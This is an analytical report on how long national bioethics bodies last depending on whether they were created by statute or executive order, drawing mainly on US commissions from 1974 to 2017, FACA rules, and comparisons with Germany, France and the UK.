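# How long national bioethics bodies last when created by statute or by executive decision

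## What national bioethics bodies do and how they can end

National bioethics bodies are standing public committees, councils and agencies that advise a government on moral questions in medicine and the life sciences or decide what clinics and researchers may do. They are fairly recent. *Nationale Ethikräte* (Fuchs 2005), a comparative survey for Germany's ethics council at the time, found that such bodies had appeared in every part of the world within about twenty years.

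National bioethics bodies vary considerably in how long they last. The last US presidential bioethics commission, which Barack Obama set up by executive order in 2009, closed by early 2017. Five years later it had no successor, and *Recommending a New Presidential Bioethics Commission*, by Wolf, Charo and colleagues, asked the White House to create one. Germany's Ethics Council and the UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses fertility clinics and embryo research, are still operating.

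The German and British bodies rest on an act of parliament, while the American one rested only on a president's order. This legal difference may help explain how long each has lasted, but it is unclear how much. A statute does not guarantee a long life, since Congress created the first two of the five major US commissions by statute and both had ended by 1983.

### Advice and regulation

An advisory body gives opinions that no one is legally bound to follow. The Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, a US body that closed in 2017, described its job on its blog as "Advice, Not Enforcement". A regulator has legal powers over others, such as the power to grant or refuse a licence.

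As Fuchs described it in 2005, the French national ethics committee, one of the oldest advisory councils, takes questions from ministers, the speaker of either parliamentary chamber and universities, and also chooses some itself. A working group of members and outside specialists debates each question, often for months, and drafts an opinion. The full committee meets about every six weeks to review the drafts, and it publishes the final opinions with any dissents attached. Councils elsewhere range from five members (Uruguay) to 51 (Italy), though most have between 15 and 25.

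A government can close an advisory council without forcing any clinic or laboratory to stop work. If it closes a licensing authority while the law still requires a licence, nobody can lawfully start work that needs one, so the government must first find someone else to issue licences. A regulator's function therefore gives it some protection, however it was founded.

### Founding instruments

A statutory body is a public body that exists under an act of the legislature, so ending it normally takes another act. An executive-created body is set up by a president, chancellor, minister or cabinet without an act of its own. Executive-created bodies take several legal forms, which differ in who can end them and in what happens if no one decides to renew or end them.

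| Founding instrument | Who can end the body | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Act of the legislature | The legislature, by another act (or a minister, if an act gives ministers that power) | It continues, unless the act contains an end date; a US advisory committee lapses after two years if the law does not settle how long it lasts |
| US executive order | Any later president, by a new order | It lapses after two years |
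| Cabinet decision | Any later cabinet | It continues on paper until terms of office or money run out |
| Charter from a minister or agency head | The same office-holder or a successor | In the US it lapses after two years; elsewhere it depends on the charter |

A bioethics body's legal basis can change over time. A presidential decree created the French committee in 1983, and parliament wrote the decree's rules into law in 1994.

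Fuchs thought that being established by statute had contributed greatly to the independence of the councils he surveyed, because it gave them broad democratic backing even where a single office had taken the initiative in creating them. This was his impression from a survey of existing councils, which is poor evidence of why others disappeared.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 applies in addition to the founding instrument and governs how federal advisory committees start, meet and end. Its current text is chapter 10 of the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2024). In December 2025, the General Services Administration's *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025) replaced the 2001 version of the detailed regulations, so older guides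 to FACA are partly out of date. The rules below follow the statute and the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), the online edition of the regulations, as they stood in August 2026.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) covers committees that the President or an agency sets up or uses to get advice, if at least one member comes from outside the federal government. It does not cover a committee whose main job is to make or carry out government decisions, so a US bioethics regulator would fall outside the Act.

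Every committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) needs a charter, a short document that lists the committee's purpose, the official it reports to, the agency that supports it, its expected cost and the planned number of meetings. The committee may not meet or take any action until the charter is filed. A designated federal officer must also call or approve each meeting and attend it.

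A committee ends two years after its creation, with two exceptions. If the President or an official created it, that person or a successor may renew it before the two years are up, but only for two years at a time. If Congress created it, it lasts as long as the law provides. This second exception applies only if the founding act sets the committee's duration, though the regulations accept an implied duration. Someone who wants a permanent committee would do well to write that into the bill.

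Even a permanent committee must file a new charter every two years. According to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a guide for Congress (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), the General Services Administration treats a statutory committee without an approved charter as "administratively inactive", and the committee can do no business. Only Congress can abolish such a committee, but an agency can stop its work by failing to file the charter.

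FACA also requires any law that creates an advisory committee to make its membership "fairly balanced" in points of view and in the functions the committee has to perform, and to include provisions against undue influence from whoever appoints the members. Presidents and agency heads must follow the same guidelines "to the extent they are applicable" when they create committees. The Act does not define fair balance. The regulations tell agencies to consider which points of view a committee needs and to recruit widely, but they also state that they create no right enforceable in court against the government. Unless the founding instrument provides otherwise, members serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them. Balance is therefore a legal duty, but it seems to offer little protection against a determined appointing official.

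The regulations class a committee as non-discretionary if a statute or a presidential directive requires it, because the agency head then has no legal say over whether it exists. A committee is discretionary if an agency set it up under its general powers, or if a statute permits the agency to have it without requiring it. Even a committee named in an act of Congress can therefore depend entirely on an agency head, who must justify it in writing at each renewal as essential to the agency's business. This report does not treat such a committee as a statutory body.

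Stuessy and Marchsteiner counted 1,021 committees in the fiscal year 2023. Statutes required 58 per cent of them, presidential directives required 3 per cent, and the remaining two in five, roughly, were discretionary. All three presidential bioethics commissions since 1996 were of the presidential type. Presidential orders in 1993 and 2019 each required agencies to close at least a third of their discretionary committees, but neither order could end a committee that a statute required.

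### Six ways to fail

The plainest way for a national bioethics body to end is abolition, in which someone with the power to do so revokes its founding instrument. This takes a visible decision, which opponents can attack. In Australia, the National Bioethics Consultative Committee, founded in 1988 to advise the health ministers, was replaced by a committee of the national medical research council. A 1992 act set the new committee's make-up and tasks. Fuchs reports that two French scholars, relying on Australian press reports, explained the change by saying that the old committee had seemed too liberal. The evidence is third-hand, but if it is right, the statute served to replace a body whose views had become unwelcome.

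A body can also lapse under a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless someone renews it. FACA in effect attaches such a clause to every committee that a president creates. Presidents often renew many committees at once. A single order of September 2023 extended more than thirty presidential committees until 30 September 2025. A president can leave a committee off such an order without giving a reason or even mentioning it, so letting a committee lapse is politically much easier than abolishing it.

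Funding is another weak point. A founding act can promise staff and offices, as FACA expects it to, but someone still has to provide them every year. Under FACA, the agency a committee reports to normally provides its support services, so a committee may depend for its staff and offices on an official it has just criticised. Fuchs found no sign that governments had used budgets to influence the councils in his survey, although many of those councils were only a few years old in 2005 and had seen little political change.

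Empty seats can also stop a body from working. Once its members' terms have run out, it cannot reach a quorum, whatever its statute provides. Legislators as well as the executive can leave seats empty. Between 1988 and 1990, a US biomedical ethics committee came to a halt because the members of Congress who oversaw it could not agree on how to fill one vacancy.

In capture by appointment, the government keeps the body's name, staff and budget but replaces its members to change what it says. This is hard to distinguish from ordinary turnover, since every government appoints people it finds sensible. The main defence is to divide the power of appointment. Fuchs found that many European councils do this because their founders assumed that whoever appoints the members will influence the council's direction. Fixed terms also help if the founding instrument rules out early dismissal.

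Finally, a government can ignore what the body produces. FACA leaves every decision to the President and federal officers. It requires the President to report to Congress, within a year of a presidential committee's public report, on what he proposes to do about the recommendations or why he will do nothing. Being ignored is also the hardest of these failures to measure. Fuchs knew of no comparative study of whether national councils' advice had changed legislation, and advice can take years to have an effect. For example, parts of the French committee's 1984 opinion on drug trials became the basis of a law in 1988.

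### Formal and working survival

A body can fail in several of these ways and still exist in law. Formal survival means that the body still exists in law, and working survival means that it has members, staff and money and still produces work. Abolition and lapse end both. Loss of funds or members ends working survival, but the body may remain in law for years. A body that has been captured, or that everybody ignores, survives in both senses, though it may no longer do what its founders wanted.

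Even a commission without a statute can end before its official term does, as the last US commission did. Caplan (2015), in *Helming the bioethics ship of state*, noted that Obama had extended its term to September 2017, some eight months past the end of his presidency, and expected it to advise the next president. According to Bioethics Today's *Dear Mr. President*, it ended in January 2017, with staff staying on to close the office and archive the reports.

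A bare count of years can mislead. A council that survives two hostile ministers in six years gives much stronger evidence of a durable design than one that lasts twelve years under a friendly government and never faces a serious threat. Some bodies are short-lived because they had a fixed task and finished it, which is not a failure. The standard example is the National Commission of the 1970s, which laid down the principles for US research on human volunteers. For a body that still exists, the count is unfinished. A fairer test is to compare a body's work before and after each change of government, taking into account whether the new government wanted it gone or changed. Such changes are few in any one country, so the conclusions will be rougher than a table of dates would suggest.

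### Digital minds

A digital mind is a computer-based system that has, or might have, experiences or interests that matter morally. The definition includes uncertain cases because a public body would probably have to start work before anyone could settle whether a given system feels anything. Existing bioethics bodies offer little precedent on digital minds. Wolf and colleagues proposed artificial intelligence as a topic for a new US commission, but they were thinking of biased algorithms in medicine and did not discuss the welfare of the machines.

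A national body on digital minds would, however, face much the same political threats. A government would create it with one of the instruments described above, and a later government could undo it in the same way. Its advice could cost companies and ministries money, as advice on embryo research can. Embryos cannot vote or complain when a council closes, and digital minds, if there are any, would have no vote either. Unlike embryos, digital minds may not exist, and a new minister who is sure that no computer can feel anything will see no purpose in the body. Under the US regulations, an agency head may end a discretionary committee early on finding that it no longer carries out the purpose for which it was set up.

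## The US commissions created by Congress, 1974–1990

Congress created three national bioethics bodies by statute: the National Commission in 1974, the President's Commission in 1978 and the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee in 1985. None was still working in 1990. The health department also set up an Ethics Advisory Board under its own regulations, and that board lasted about two years.

*Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993) is the fullest account of all four. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress that has since closed, wrote it after three senators asked in September 1992 what earlier commissions could teach Congress if it wanted to create another. Where accounts differ on dates, this section uses those in the agency's review, which reprints the founding acts and charters.

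| Body | Founding instrument | Who chose the members | First closing date | Money | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Commission | National Research Act, 1974 | Health secretary | 30 days after its final report | About $5 million in total | Finished its work and closed, 1978 |
| President's Commission | Public Law 95-622, 1978 | President | 31 December 1982 | Up to $5 million a year authorised | Sunset clause, March 1983, after one extension |
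| Ethics Advisory Board | Health department regulations, 1975 | Health secretary | Two years after each charter | About $1.3 million a year in the 1979 charter | The department disbanded it, 1980 |
| Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee | Public Law 99-158, 1985 | Twelve members of Congress | September 1988 | $2–3 million a year authorised | Expired without a report, September 1989 |

### The National Commission

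In 1972 newspapers revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing untreated syphilis in Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. It had withheld penicillin from them long after it became the preferred treatment. In 1974 the National Research Act created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. The secretary of health, education and welfare appointed its eleven members, exactly five of whom had to be researchers who had worked with human subjects. The commission had no appropriation of its own, but the department gave it about $5 million over its life. It hired sixteen staff in its first year.

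The act also gave the commission 24 months from the time its members took office, another 90 days to write a final report, and 30 days after that to close. On that timetable it would have closed during 1977, but it worked until 1978. Its best-known document, the Belmont Report, dates from that year and set out the ethical principles for research on human beings. The department wrote those principles into its regulations.

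Two clauses gave the commission more influence than an advisory body usually has. The department could not fund most research on living human fetuses until the commission made recommendations on it. The act also contained what the Office of Technology Assessment calls a forcing clause, which required the secretary to publish each recommendation within 60 days and, within another 180 days, either act on it or publish reasons for refusing. The commission issued its report on fetal research in May 1975, and by July the department had turned the recommendations into regulations.

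After the commission disbanded, the department began to ignore the clause requiring it to respond to the commission. It proposed rules on research with people in mental institutions but never made them final, which the Office of Technology Assessment called a violation of the law. The requirement seems to have worked only while the commission existed.

The 1974 act also provided for a permanent successor, a National Advisory Council with seven to fifteen appointed members. Congress exempted this council from the section of the Federal Advisory Committee Act that ends committees after two years, so on paper it was the most durable of these bodies. It apparently never started work. The Office of Technology Assessment does not list it among the federal bioethics bodies it reviewed, and a departmental charter of December 1976 refers to the appointment of its members as still to come.

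### The President's Commission

In November 1978 Congress created the President's Commission to study ethical problems in medical practice as well as in research. It was independent of the health department. The president appointed all eleven members: three researchers, three people from medicine or health care, and five from fields such as law, ethics and theology. The Senate had to confirm the chair. Congress authorised $5 million for each of four fiscal years and set 31 December 1982 as the closing date. Appointments and funding came late, and the commission did not meet until January 1980, after more than a quarter of its allotted time had passed.

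Congress gave the commission a list of topics, including informed consent and the definition of death, and allowed it to add others. States across the country based new laws on its report on defining death. The commission started *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* (1983) on its own initiative, and the Office of Technology Assessment considered it probably the most influential of the commission's reports. Ten years later courts and legislatures were still relying on it.

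Jimmy Carter appointed the commission's first members, and Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981. Eight new members joined between February and August 1982, according to the membership list in the National Academies' *Past Commissions and Advisory Boards*, which gave Reagan's appointees eight of the eleven seats. The statute did not prevent this turnover. It staggered the first members' terms, and seven of the original eleven terms had expired by the summer of 1982.

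The commission still kept its chair, Morris Abram, and its executive director, Alexander Capron, until the end, and it published several of its major reports in its last three months. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that the commission had kept its distance from political influence, and doubted that one inside the health department would have survived the politics of the early 1980s. But the change of president was only a mild test, because there is no sign that Reagan tried to close the commission or stop a report.

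Congress extended the commission's term once, by three months, and it expired in March 1983. The commission had recommended that a similar body follow it.

### The Ethics Advisory Board

The President's Commission contributed to the end of a body meant to be permanent. In August 1975 the health department published regulations that required the secretary to set up one or more ethics boards and barred the department from funding any research on human in vitro fertilisation (IVF) until a board had given its opinion on whether the project was ethically acceptable. The National Commission also recommended a continuing body, and the funding ban made that recommendation awkward to refuse.

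The Ethics Advisory Board began work in 1978. Its first charter estimated costs at $90,000 a year, including staff. A second charter, in January 1979, widened the board's remit and raised the estimate to about $1.27 million. The board met about twenty times. In 1979 it reported on the conditions under which the department could fund IVF research.

By then the President's Commission had been authorized but was not yet operating, and politicians thought it and the board duplicated each other. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this a mistake, because the board's job was to examine particular kinds of research as they came up, whereas the commission debated general questions. Congress persuaded the department to divert the board's money to the commission. In 1980 the department disbanded the board on instructions from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

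The regulations stayed in force and required the department to have a board, so the department was breaking its own rules. They also required a board's opinion before any IVF project could receive federal money, so that funding stopped. The National Institutes of Health estimated that scientists held back more than 100 grant applications between 1980 and 1987 because no board existed to review them. In 1988 the department promised to re-establish the board and published a draft charter. Nearly 200 people signed comments on it, with a clear majority in favour. Officials revised the draft, but nobody signed it before Reagan left office, and no board appeared under George H. W. Bush. The gap had lasted thirteen years by the time the Office of Technology Assessment published its review.

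This case weakens the idea that a body is safe if other people's work depends on its approval, because mandatory review protects the body only if the government wants the work to continue. Federally funded IVF research needed the board's approval, and the government let the research stop. The Carter administration closed the board because of confusion over roles and money, but a later administration that disliked embryo research could keep a funding ban without having to propose one, by leaving the board unfilled.

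The lack of a board also caused trouble in other fields. In 1988 the National Institutes of Health needed advice on transplanting fetal tissue into people with Parkinson's disease and had to assemble a temporary panel, while the department suspended funding for transplants that used tissue from induced abortions. The panel found such funding acceptable, by 17 votes to 4 according to the Office of Technology Assessment, or 18 to 3 according to Fletcher's *Abortion Politics, Science, and Research Ethics*. In November 1989 the health secretary rejected the advice and extended the suspension indefinitely. President Clinton lifted it in January 1993.

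### The Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee

In 1985 Congress tried again, this time with a bioethics body of its own. The Health Research Extension Act created a Biomedical Ethics Board of legislators and a Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee to carry out the studies. The Act authorised $12 million over fiscal years 1986 to 1990.

The Board came first. It had six senators and six representatives, half from each party. The Senate majority and minority leaders each chose three senators, and the Speaker of the House chose three representatives from each party. These appointments took nearly a year.

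The Board then had to choose the committee's fourteen members. According to Hostetler, in *Split on Abortion Delays Bioethics Panel*, each candidate needed the votes of at least eight of the twelve legislators, so any five could block a name. The legislators agreed on twelve experts but then split over abortion and could not fill the last two seats, which the act reserved for citizens with no special expertise. Filling the committee took nearly two and a half years.

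The committee first met in September 1988, less than a week before it was due to expire. It evidently received more time, because it met again in February 1989 to discuss human genetic engineering. It also had to cover fetal research and the feeding of dying patients. The Board had balanced the committee between opponents and supporters of abortion rights, expecting its members to divide differently on other questions. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this was already becoming apparent at the second meeting. Capron (1989), a committee member who had earlier worked on the staff of the President's Commission, described both bodies in *Bioethics on the Congressional Agenda* as "poised to take up their mandate" after a precarious start.

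The work then stopped because the Board could not choose a chair. The position had to alternate between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. When the Senate's turn came in 1989, the Board's senators deadlocked over the choice, again because of abortion, and the act provided no way to break a tie. Congress cut the committee's proposed budget, which would have paid for twelve staff, and made spending conditional on a fully constituted committee. With two full-time staff and no usable budget, the committee expired in September 1989 without issuing a report. It had existed in law for about four years and had met twice.

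Other accounts give different dates. Briggle and Mitcham's *Bioethics Committees and Commissions* dates the Board's creation to 1986, which is probably when it got its members. Some lists date the committee's end to 1990, the last year for which the act authorised money.

### Time limits

Congress put time limits on these three bodies, which removed most of the protection that a statute offers. When an act contains a closing date, the body's supporters, rather than its opponents, have to win a vote, and the supporters of the President's Commission won only a three-month extension. The three endings therefore refute the claim that statutory bodies last, but they are weak evidence about bodies with open-ended statutes.

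Two American statutes in these years provided for permanent bioethics bodies. The 1974 act included a permanent council, which apparently never had any members. New Jersey's legislature created a permanent bioethics commission in 1985 and gave four of its own members seats on it. A former staff member told the Office of Technology Assessment that three of the four disapproved of the commission and spent much of their time trying to disband it. By 1993 the commission had no funding.

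In neighbouring New York, Governor Mario Cuomo set up a bioethics task force at about the same time. It was still working in 1993, and by then the state had enacted all of its recommendations in some form. The executive-created body did better in this comparison, but Cuomo was still governor in 1993, so the task force had not yet been through a change of governor.

One could argue that the federal commissions were meant to be temporary and that only the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee failed to do what Congress asked. The National Commission completed its reports, and the President's Commission covered its required topics and added three more. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that three of the four federal bodies were widely regarded as successes. It found little support for a permanent general commission, which people feared would become "a self-perpetuating body in search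 of a mission". One former member of the National Commission recalled that by the end the members' ideas had become less fresh and their responses reflexive.

This is largely right about the reports but less convincing about what happened afterwards, since the department stopped answering the National Commission's recommendations after the commission closed. Both commissions also recommended a further body before they closed, so their members evidently thought one was still needed.

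The Office of Technology Assessment wanted a standing board for research proposals, because new ones that raise ethical questions can arrive at any time. It estimated that a board with five staff inside an existing agency would cost $744,000 a year, compared with $1.92 million a year for an independent four-year commission with twelve staff. Even after these failures, it expected that Congress would have to protect the board by requiring it in law, because Clinton had just ordered agencies to cut committees that no statute required.

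### Appointment by divided legislators

Dividing the power of appointment guards against capture, but the history of the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee shows that it can also prevent a body from starting, depending on how the power is divided. Party leaders in the Senate each filled their own seats on the Board without needing each other's consent, which was slow but worked. The Board then had to appoint the committee, and eight of its twelve legislators had to agree on every name. This process took up most of the committee's authorized term.

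An even split between the parties does not by itself explain the failure. Congress modeled the Board on the one that oversaw the Office of Technology Assessment, which also had twelve legislators divided equally by chamber and party. The Office was still producing reports in 1993.

Abortion alone does not explain the committee's failure either. As *Another Bioethics Commission?* pointed out, the National Commission reported on fetal research and the President's Commission on genetic screening, and both largely avoided the abortion dispute. In each case, a single official had appointed all the members. But politics had also changed. In the Office of Technology Assessment's view, politicians mostly acted as patrons of bioethics commissions in the 1970s and began to interfere in them in the 1980s. A National Academies publication blamed the anti-abortion stance of the Reagan and Bush administrations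 and mutual distrust in Congress. With only one failed committee to examine, it is impossible to tell how much of the failure was due to the voting rule and how much to the politics of the period.

The Office of Technology Assessment found no consensus on the best way to appoint members. Members of successful commissions had been appointed by a president, by an agency head, or under a formula that divided the seats between the president and congressional leaders. Such a formula would have spared the committee its long search for eight votes, and a tie-breaking rule would have given the Board a chair in 1989.

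## The US commissions created by presidents, 1995–2017

After the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee failed, the United States had no general bioethics body until Bill Clinton created one by executive order in October 1995. George W. Bush and Barack Obama each later set up another. All three bodies would expire after two years unless the president renewed them, but each lasted longer than any of the three bodies Congress had created.

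Most of the dates in this table come from the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, which prints every executive order and notes later changes to it.

| Body | Created | Renewed | Stopped working | Ended in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Bioethics Advisory Commission (Clinton) | 3 October 1995 | 1997, 1999 | 2001 | 3 October 2001 |
| President's Council on Bioethics (Bush) | 28 November 2001 | 2003, 2005, 2007 | June 2009 | By 24 November 2009 |
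| Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues (Obama) | 24 November 2009 | 2011, 2013, 2015 | Last meeting in August 2016 | 30 September 2017 |

### How each body ended

Clinton signed the order creating the National Bioethics Advisory Commission on the day he presented an official report on Cold War radiation experiments on people. The order gave federal agencies 120 days to review how they protected research subjects and report the results to the commission (govinfo, 1995). According to the Clinton White House, the commission first met on 4 October 1996, about eight months after those reports were due and halfway through its two-year term.

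Clinton extended the commission's term twice. The Federal Register's *Further Amendment to Executive Order 12975* (1997) moved the closing date to October 1999, and the Federal Register's *Amendment to Executive Order 12975, as Amended, National Bioethics Advisory Commission* (1999) moved it to 3 October 2001, more than eight months into Bush's presidency. Bush left its members in place but let the commission expire. Just before it was due to close, he extended a batch of other committees to 2003 in the White House's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2001). Two years later he revoked the commission's founding order, along with those of other committees that had ended or finished their work, in the Federal Register's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2003).

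Bush created the President's Council on Bioethics eight weeks after Clinton's commission closed. He renewed it in September 2003, 2005 and 2007, according to the editors' notes in the Federal Register (2001). If the last renewal ran for the usual two years, the council had until the end of September 2009. But in June 2009 the Obama administration told the members that it no longer needed them. *The President's Council on Bioethics*, The New Atlantis's archive of the council's publications, gives that month as the council's end. Obama did not replace Bush's founding order until November, when he created his own commission. Bush's order gave members two-year terms and let them stay on until the president appointed successors, but this did not prevent the Obama administration from dismissing them.

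Obama's commission began work in the spring of 2010, once all thirteen members were in place. The notes in the Federal Register (2009) list an order dated 23 November 2011, the day before the commission's first two years ended, which was evidently its first renewal. According to the notes, Obama also continued it in 2013 and 2015. The commission held its last meeting at the end of August 2016, more than two months before the election. It is unclear why it stopped so early. It had almost entirely shut down by the time Donald Trump took office, so he did not close it.

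Obama's bioethics commission legally continued into Trump's presidency. The Federal Register's *Continuance or Reestablishment of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2015) lists forty committees that Obama extended until 30 September 2017. The day before that deadline, the Trump White House published its own list, which kept thirty of the forty but left out the bioethics commission.

### "Dissolved with each administration"

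Of the three commissions, only Bush's council was dissolved when the administration changed. Clinton's commission kept working under Bush until its term ran out, and Obama's stopped meeting before he left office.

No president has renewed a bioethics commission he inherited. But all three changes of president were also changes of party, so it is unclear whether presidents want a commission of their own or simply do not want one chosen by the other party. Joe Biden, who had been Obama's vice-president, could have revived Obama's commission in 2021 but did not, so sharing a party with the founder is evidently not enough to make a president bring a commission back.

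The two-year limit also seems to have done less damage than one might expect. The three bodies needed eight renewals while the presidents who created them were in office, and received them all. The President's Commission, which was created by statute, needed an extension from Congress and got three months. A body created by executive order is very easy to keep going while the president supports it, but is at risk when that president leaves office. A renewal signed shortly before then can extend its life into the next presidency, but the new president does not have to use it.

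### Why each president wanted his own

The three founding orders gave the commissions different jobs, and that of Clinton's commission was fairly narrow. It advised federal agencies on research into human biology and behaviour. Its advice was mainly for the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy within the government. The commission's first priorities were the protection of research subjects and the use of genetic information, and it needed the council's approval to add topics of its own.

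Bush wanted a more philosophical body. His order, the Federal Register's *Creation of the President’s Council on Bioethics* (2001), called for "fundamental inquiry into the human and moral significance" of new biology and medicine. It also let the council present several competing views on a question without trying to settle on one. Leon Kass, the first chair, thought this would lead to a deeper understanding than a search for consensus.

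Obama's order restored a focus on policy by requiring his commission to identify and promote ethically responsible practices and to recommend "any legal, regulatory, or policy actions" it thought appropriate. The order also required one to three members to come from the executive branch, whereas Bush had barred government employees from his council.

The change of style affected how the two bodies reported on cloning. In 1997 Clinton's commission concluded that trying to create a child by cloning was morally unacceptable, partly because it was unsafe, and recommended a law against it. In 2002 the members of Bush's council also opposed cloning to produce children, but they split over cloning embryos for medical research, and the council published both positions. Ten members wanted a four-year moratorium, and seven wanted to allow the research under regulation.

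Presidents also chose members with different views. Thomas Murray, a member of Clinton's commission, told the journalist Alex Philippidis in 2011 that it had included members with pro-life sympathies but no ideological spokesperson for that side. Bush's council leaned toward the pro-life side. In 2004, his administration dismissed the biologist Elizabeth Blackburn, one of the council's critics of the president's position. She and Janet Rowley, another member, then published an article accusing the council of distorting the promise of biomedical research. A president can therefore change a commission's balance without a change of government.

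People still disagree about why Obama ended the Bush council. The official reason was that the council was too philosophical and he wanted practical policy options. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bring Back the President’s Council on Bioethics* argues that he more likely feared criticism from its members, because he had lifted restrictions on federal funding for embryo research. This is a guess about motive, while the official reason at least fits the order Obama signed in November. But the two explanations are compatible, since a president who has just reversed his predecessor's policy on embryos has little use for a panel that predecessor chose.

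### A body the president listens to

There is a reasonable case for letting each president choose a commission's members. Jonathan Moreno, who worked for Clinton's and Obama's panels, disagreed with much of what the Bush council did but told Philippidis that Bush "had the right to appoint who he wanted". He thought commissions had worked largely independently once their members were appointed, and pointed out that members who felt pressure from the White House could resign.

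A president is also more likely to use advice from people he has chosen. After the news of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in February 1997, Clinton gave his commission 90 days to report on human cloning. He received the report on 9 June and sent Congress a draft bill based on its main recommendations the same day. In 2010, after a team led by the geneticist Craig Venter announced a key step towards a fully synthetic organism, Obama gave his commission 180 days to report on the ethics of synthetic biology, and it met the deadline. Bush seems unlikely to have given Clinton's appointees such an urgent question, or Obama to have given one to Bush's.

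This influence has limits. Murray acknowledged that a cynic could say that few if any of his commission's specific recommendations became law or policy. He thought its real contribution was to set the terms in which others then argued. White House attention also has a drawback, since the president can interrupt the commission's work. Obama's commission had to take up the 1940s US experiments in which researchers deliberately infected people in Guatemala with sexually transmitted diseases. Murray said that commissions plan work on important but less visible questions and then get "ambushed by some hot issue".

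The larger problem is lost continuity. Each new body needs members, staff and a programme of work, and until it has them there is no commission to consult. Clinton's commission first met a year after it was created. After Obama dismissed Bush's council, the country had no working commission for most of a year. New commissions also revisit topics that earlier ones covered. Several examined the protection of research subjects, which had been the National Commission's main task in the 1970s.

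Some recommendations take longer to carry out than any of the three presidential bodies lasted, which was less than eight years in each case. In 1981 the President's Commission proposed a single set of rules for all federal research on human subjects. Agencies accepted the idea but needed about ten years to agree on the text, known as the Common Rule. It was adopted after the commission had closed. Once a commission closes, however, its recommendations depend on officials to continue the work, and nobody has the specific job of asking them what became of those recommendations.

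### Capron's proposal

In 2017, Alexander Capron, who had run the staff of the President's Commission, proposed combining the two models by having Congress create the commission and the president appoint its members. He wanted both branches to have a stake in the work because many bioethical questions need legislation as well as executive action.

Capron wanted the commission to have no closing date. Its members would come from outside the government and serve limited, staggered terms. The statute would assign it some tasks, and the president or the commission could add others. Congress could also require federal agencies to answer its recommendations by a deadline, as it had done for the National Commission and the President's Commission. Capron admitted that this requirement was weaker than it looked, since an agency that missed the deadline would face consequences only if Congress was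 unhappy enough to act.

His model was France, where the national committee has worked under many governments, with presidents filling vacancies as they arose. He preferred this to the American practice of starting a new commission under each president.

The proposal would have removed two causes of failure from the 1980s, the closing date and legislators' deadlock over appointments. It would have done less to prevent capture by appointment, since the President's Commission also had staggered terms and Reagan soon filled most of its seats. Capron saw benefits in this turnover. He thought new members linked a commission to the current administration and gave its draft reports an early test, because the reports had to persuade people who had not helped write them.

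This is plausible if the president wants a commission but prefers different members. A president who wants no commission could refuse to fill seats as terms expire, and Capron's design has no obvious way to prevent that. It would help to let members stay until they are replaced, as the orders for all three presidential bodies eventually did, although members also resign and die. Congress would still have to appropriate money each year. The main difference is that a hostile president would have to starve a legally required body, in public and possibly for years, instead of leaving it off a list.

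### The gap since 2017

Nobody has enacted Capron's proposal, and no president since Obama has appointed a bioethics commission. Early in Trump's first term, the bioethicist Craig Klugman urged him in Bioethics Today to create one, but predicted that he would not because he did not seem interested in such questions. Klugman also described the conservative writer Wesley Smith's proposal for a "populist" commission that would include campaigners and sponsor debates in the media.

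In 2022 the leadership of the National Academy of Sciences convened a working group to make the case to Biden for a new bioethics commission. Wolf and colleagues argued that the pandemic had raised questions about rationing scarce treatments and testing vaccines quickly, and that the country had no national commission to debate them. They suggested modeling a new executive order on the earlier ones. Capron, a co-author, had not necessarily changed his mind about a statute, but a president can sign an order faster than Congress can pass a law.

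Biden did not create a commission. Soon after he took office in 2021, his administration closed a narrower ethics board at the National Institutes of Health. The first Trump administration had set up that board about two years earlier, in 2019, to review applications for research with fetal tissue from elective abortions.

Conservatives have asked for a commission too. Before Trump's second term began, the National Catholic Bioethics Center urged him to create a council like Bush's. It quoted the 2022 appeal approvingly, although it described the scholars behind the appeal as mainly liberal. The committees that Trump renewed until September 2027 include no bioethics body (Federal Register, 2025).

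In July 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, introduced the Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act, which would establish by statute a US Commission on Human Dignity to advise Congress on artificial intelligence, biotechnology, neuroscience and other fields. The Center for Bioethics and Culture (2026), an advocacy group that works mainly on reproductive technologies, welcomed the bill as a revival of the Bush council's tradition. Two scholars at the group's institute had been members of that council. The bill has support from both parties, but so did the congressional committee of the 1980s, and much would depend on who appoints the members.

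Liberal and conservative bioethicists agree that the United States should have a commission, but they want different kinds. Wolf and colleagues asked for a diverse membership and attention to health inequities. The National Catholic Bioethics Center wants a commission whose work centres on human dignity, and regards Obama's as largely a rubber stamp. A president who creates either kind will annoy supporters of the other, while going without one seems to have done Trump and Biden very little harm.

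### The science council that keeps coming back

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts, also exists only by executive order. Obama's 2015 list gave it the same expiry date as his bioethics commission. Two years later, Trump renewed PCAST and let the bioethics commission lapse. Because the two bodies had the same legal form, that form cannot explain why he treated them differently.

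Biden also had a PCAST, and Trump launched a new one in January 2025. It existed only on paper for fourteen months, until Trump named its first thirteen members in March 2026. Almost all of them were current or former heads of large technology companies, according to *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026). R&D World's *A science council without scientists* reported that only one was an academic, whereas twenty of the thirty members under Biden had belonged to the National Academies. Critics saw conflicts of interest, since several of the new members run companies that the government regulates.

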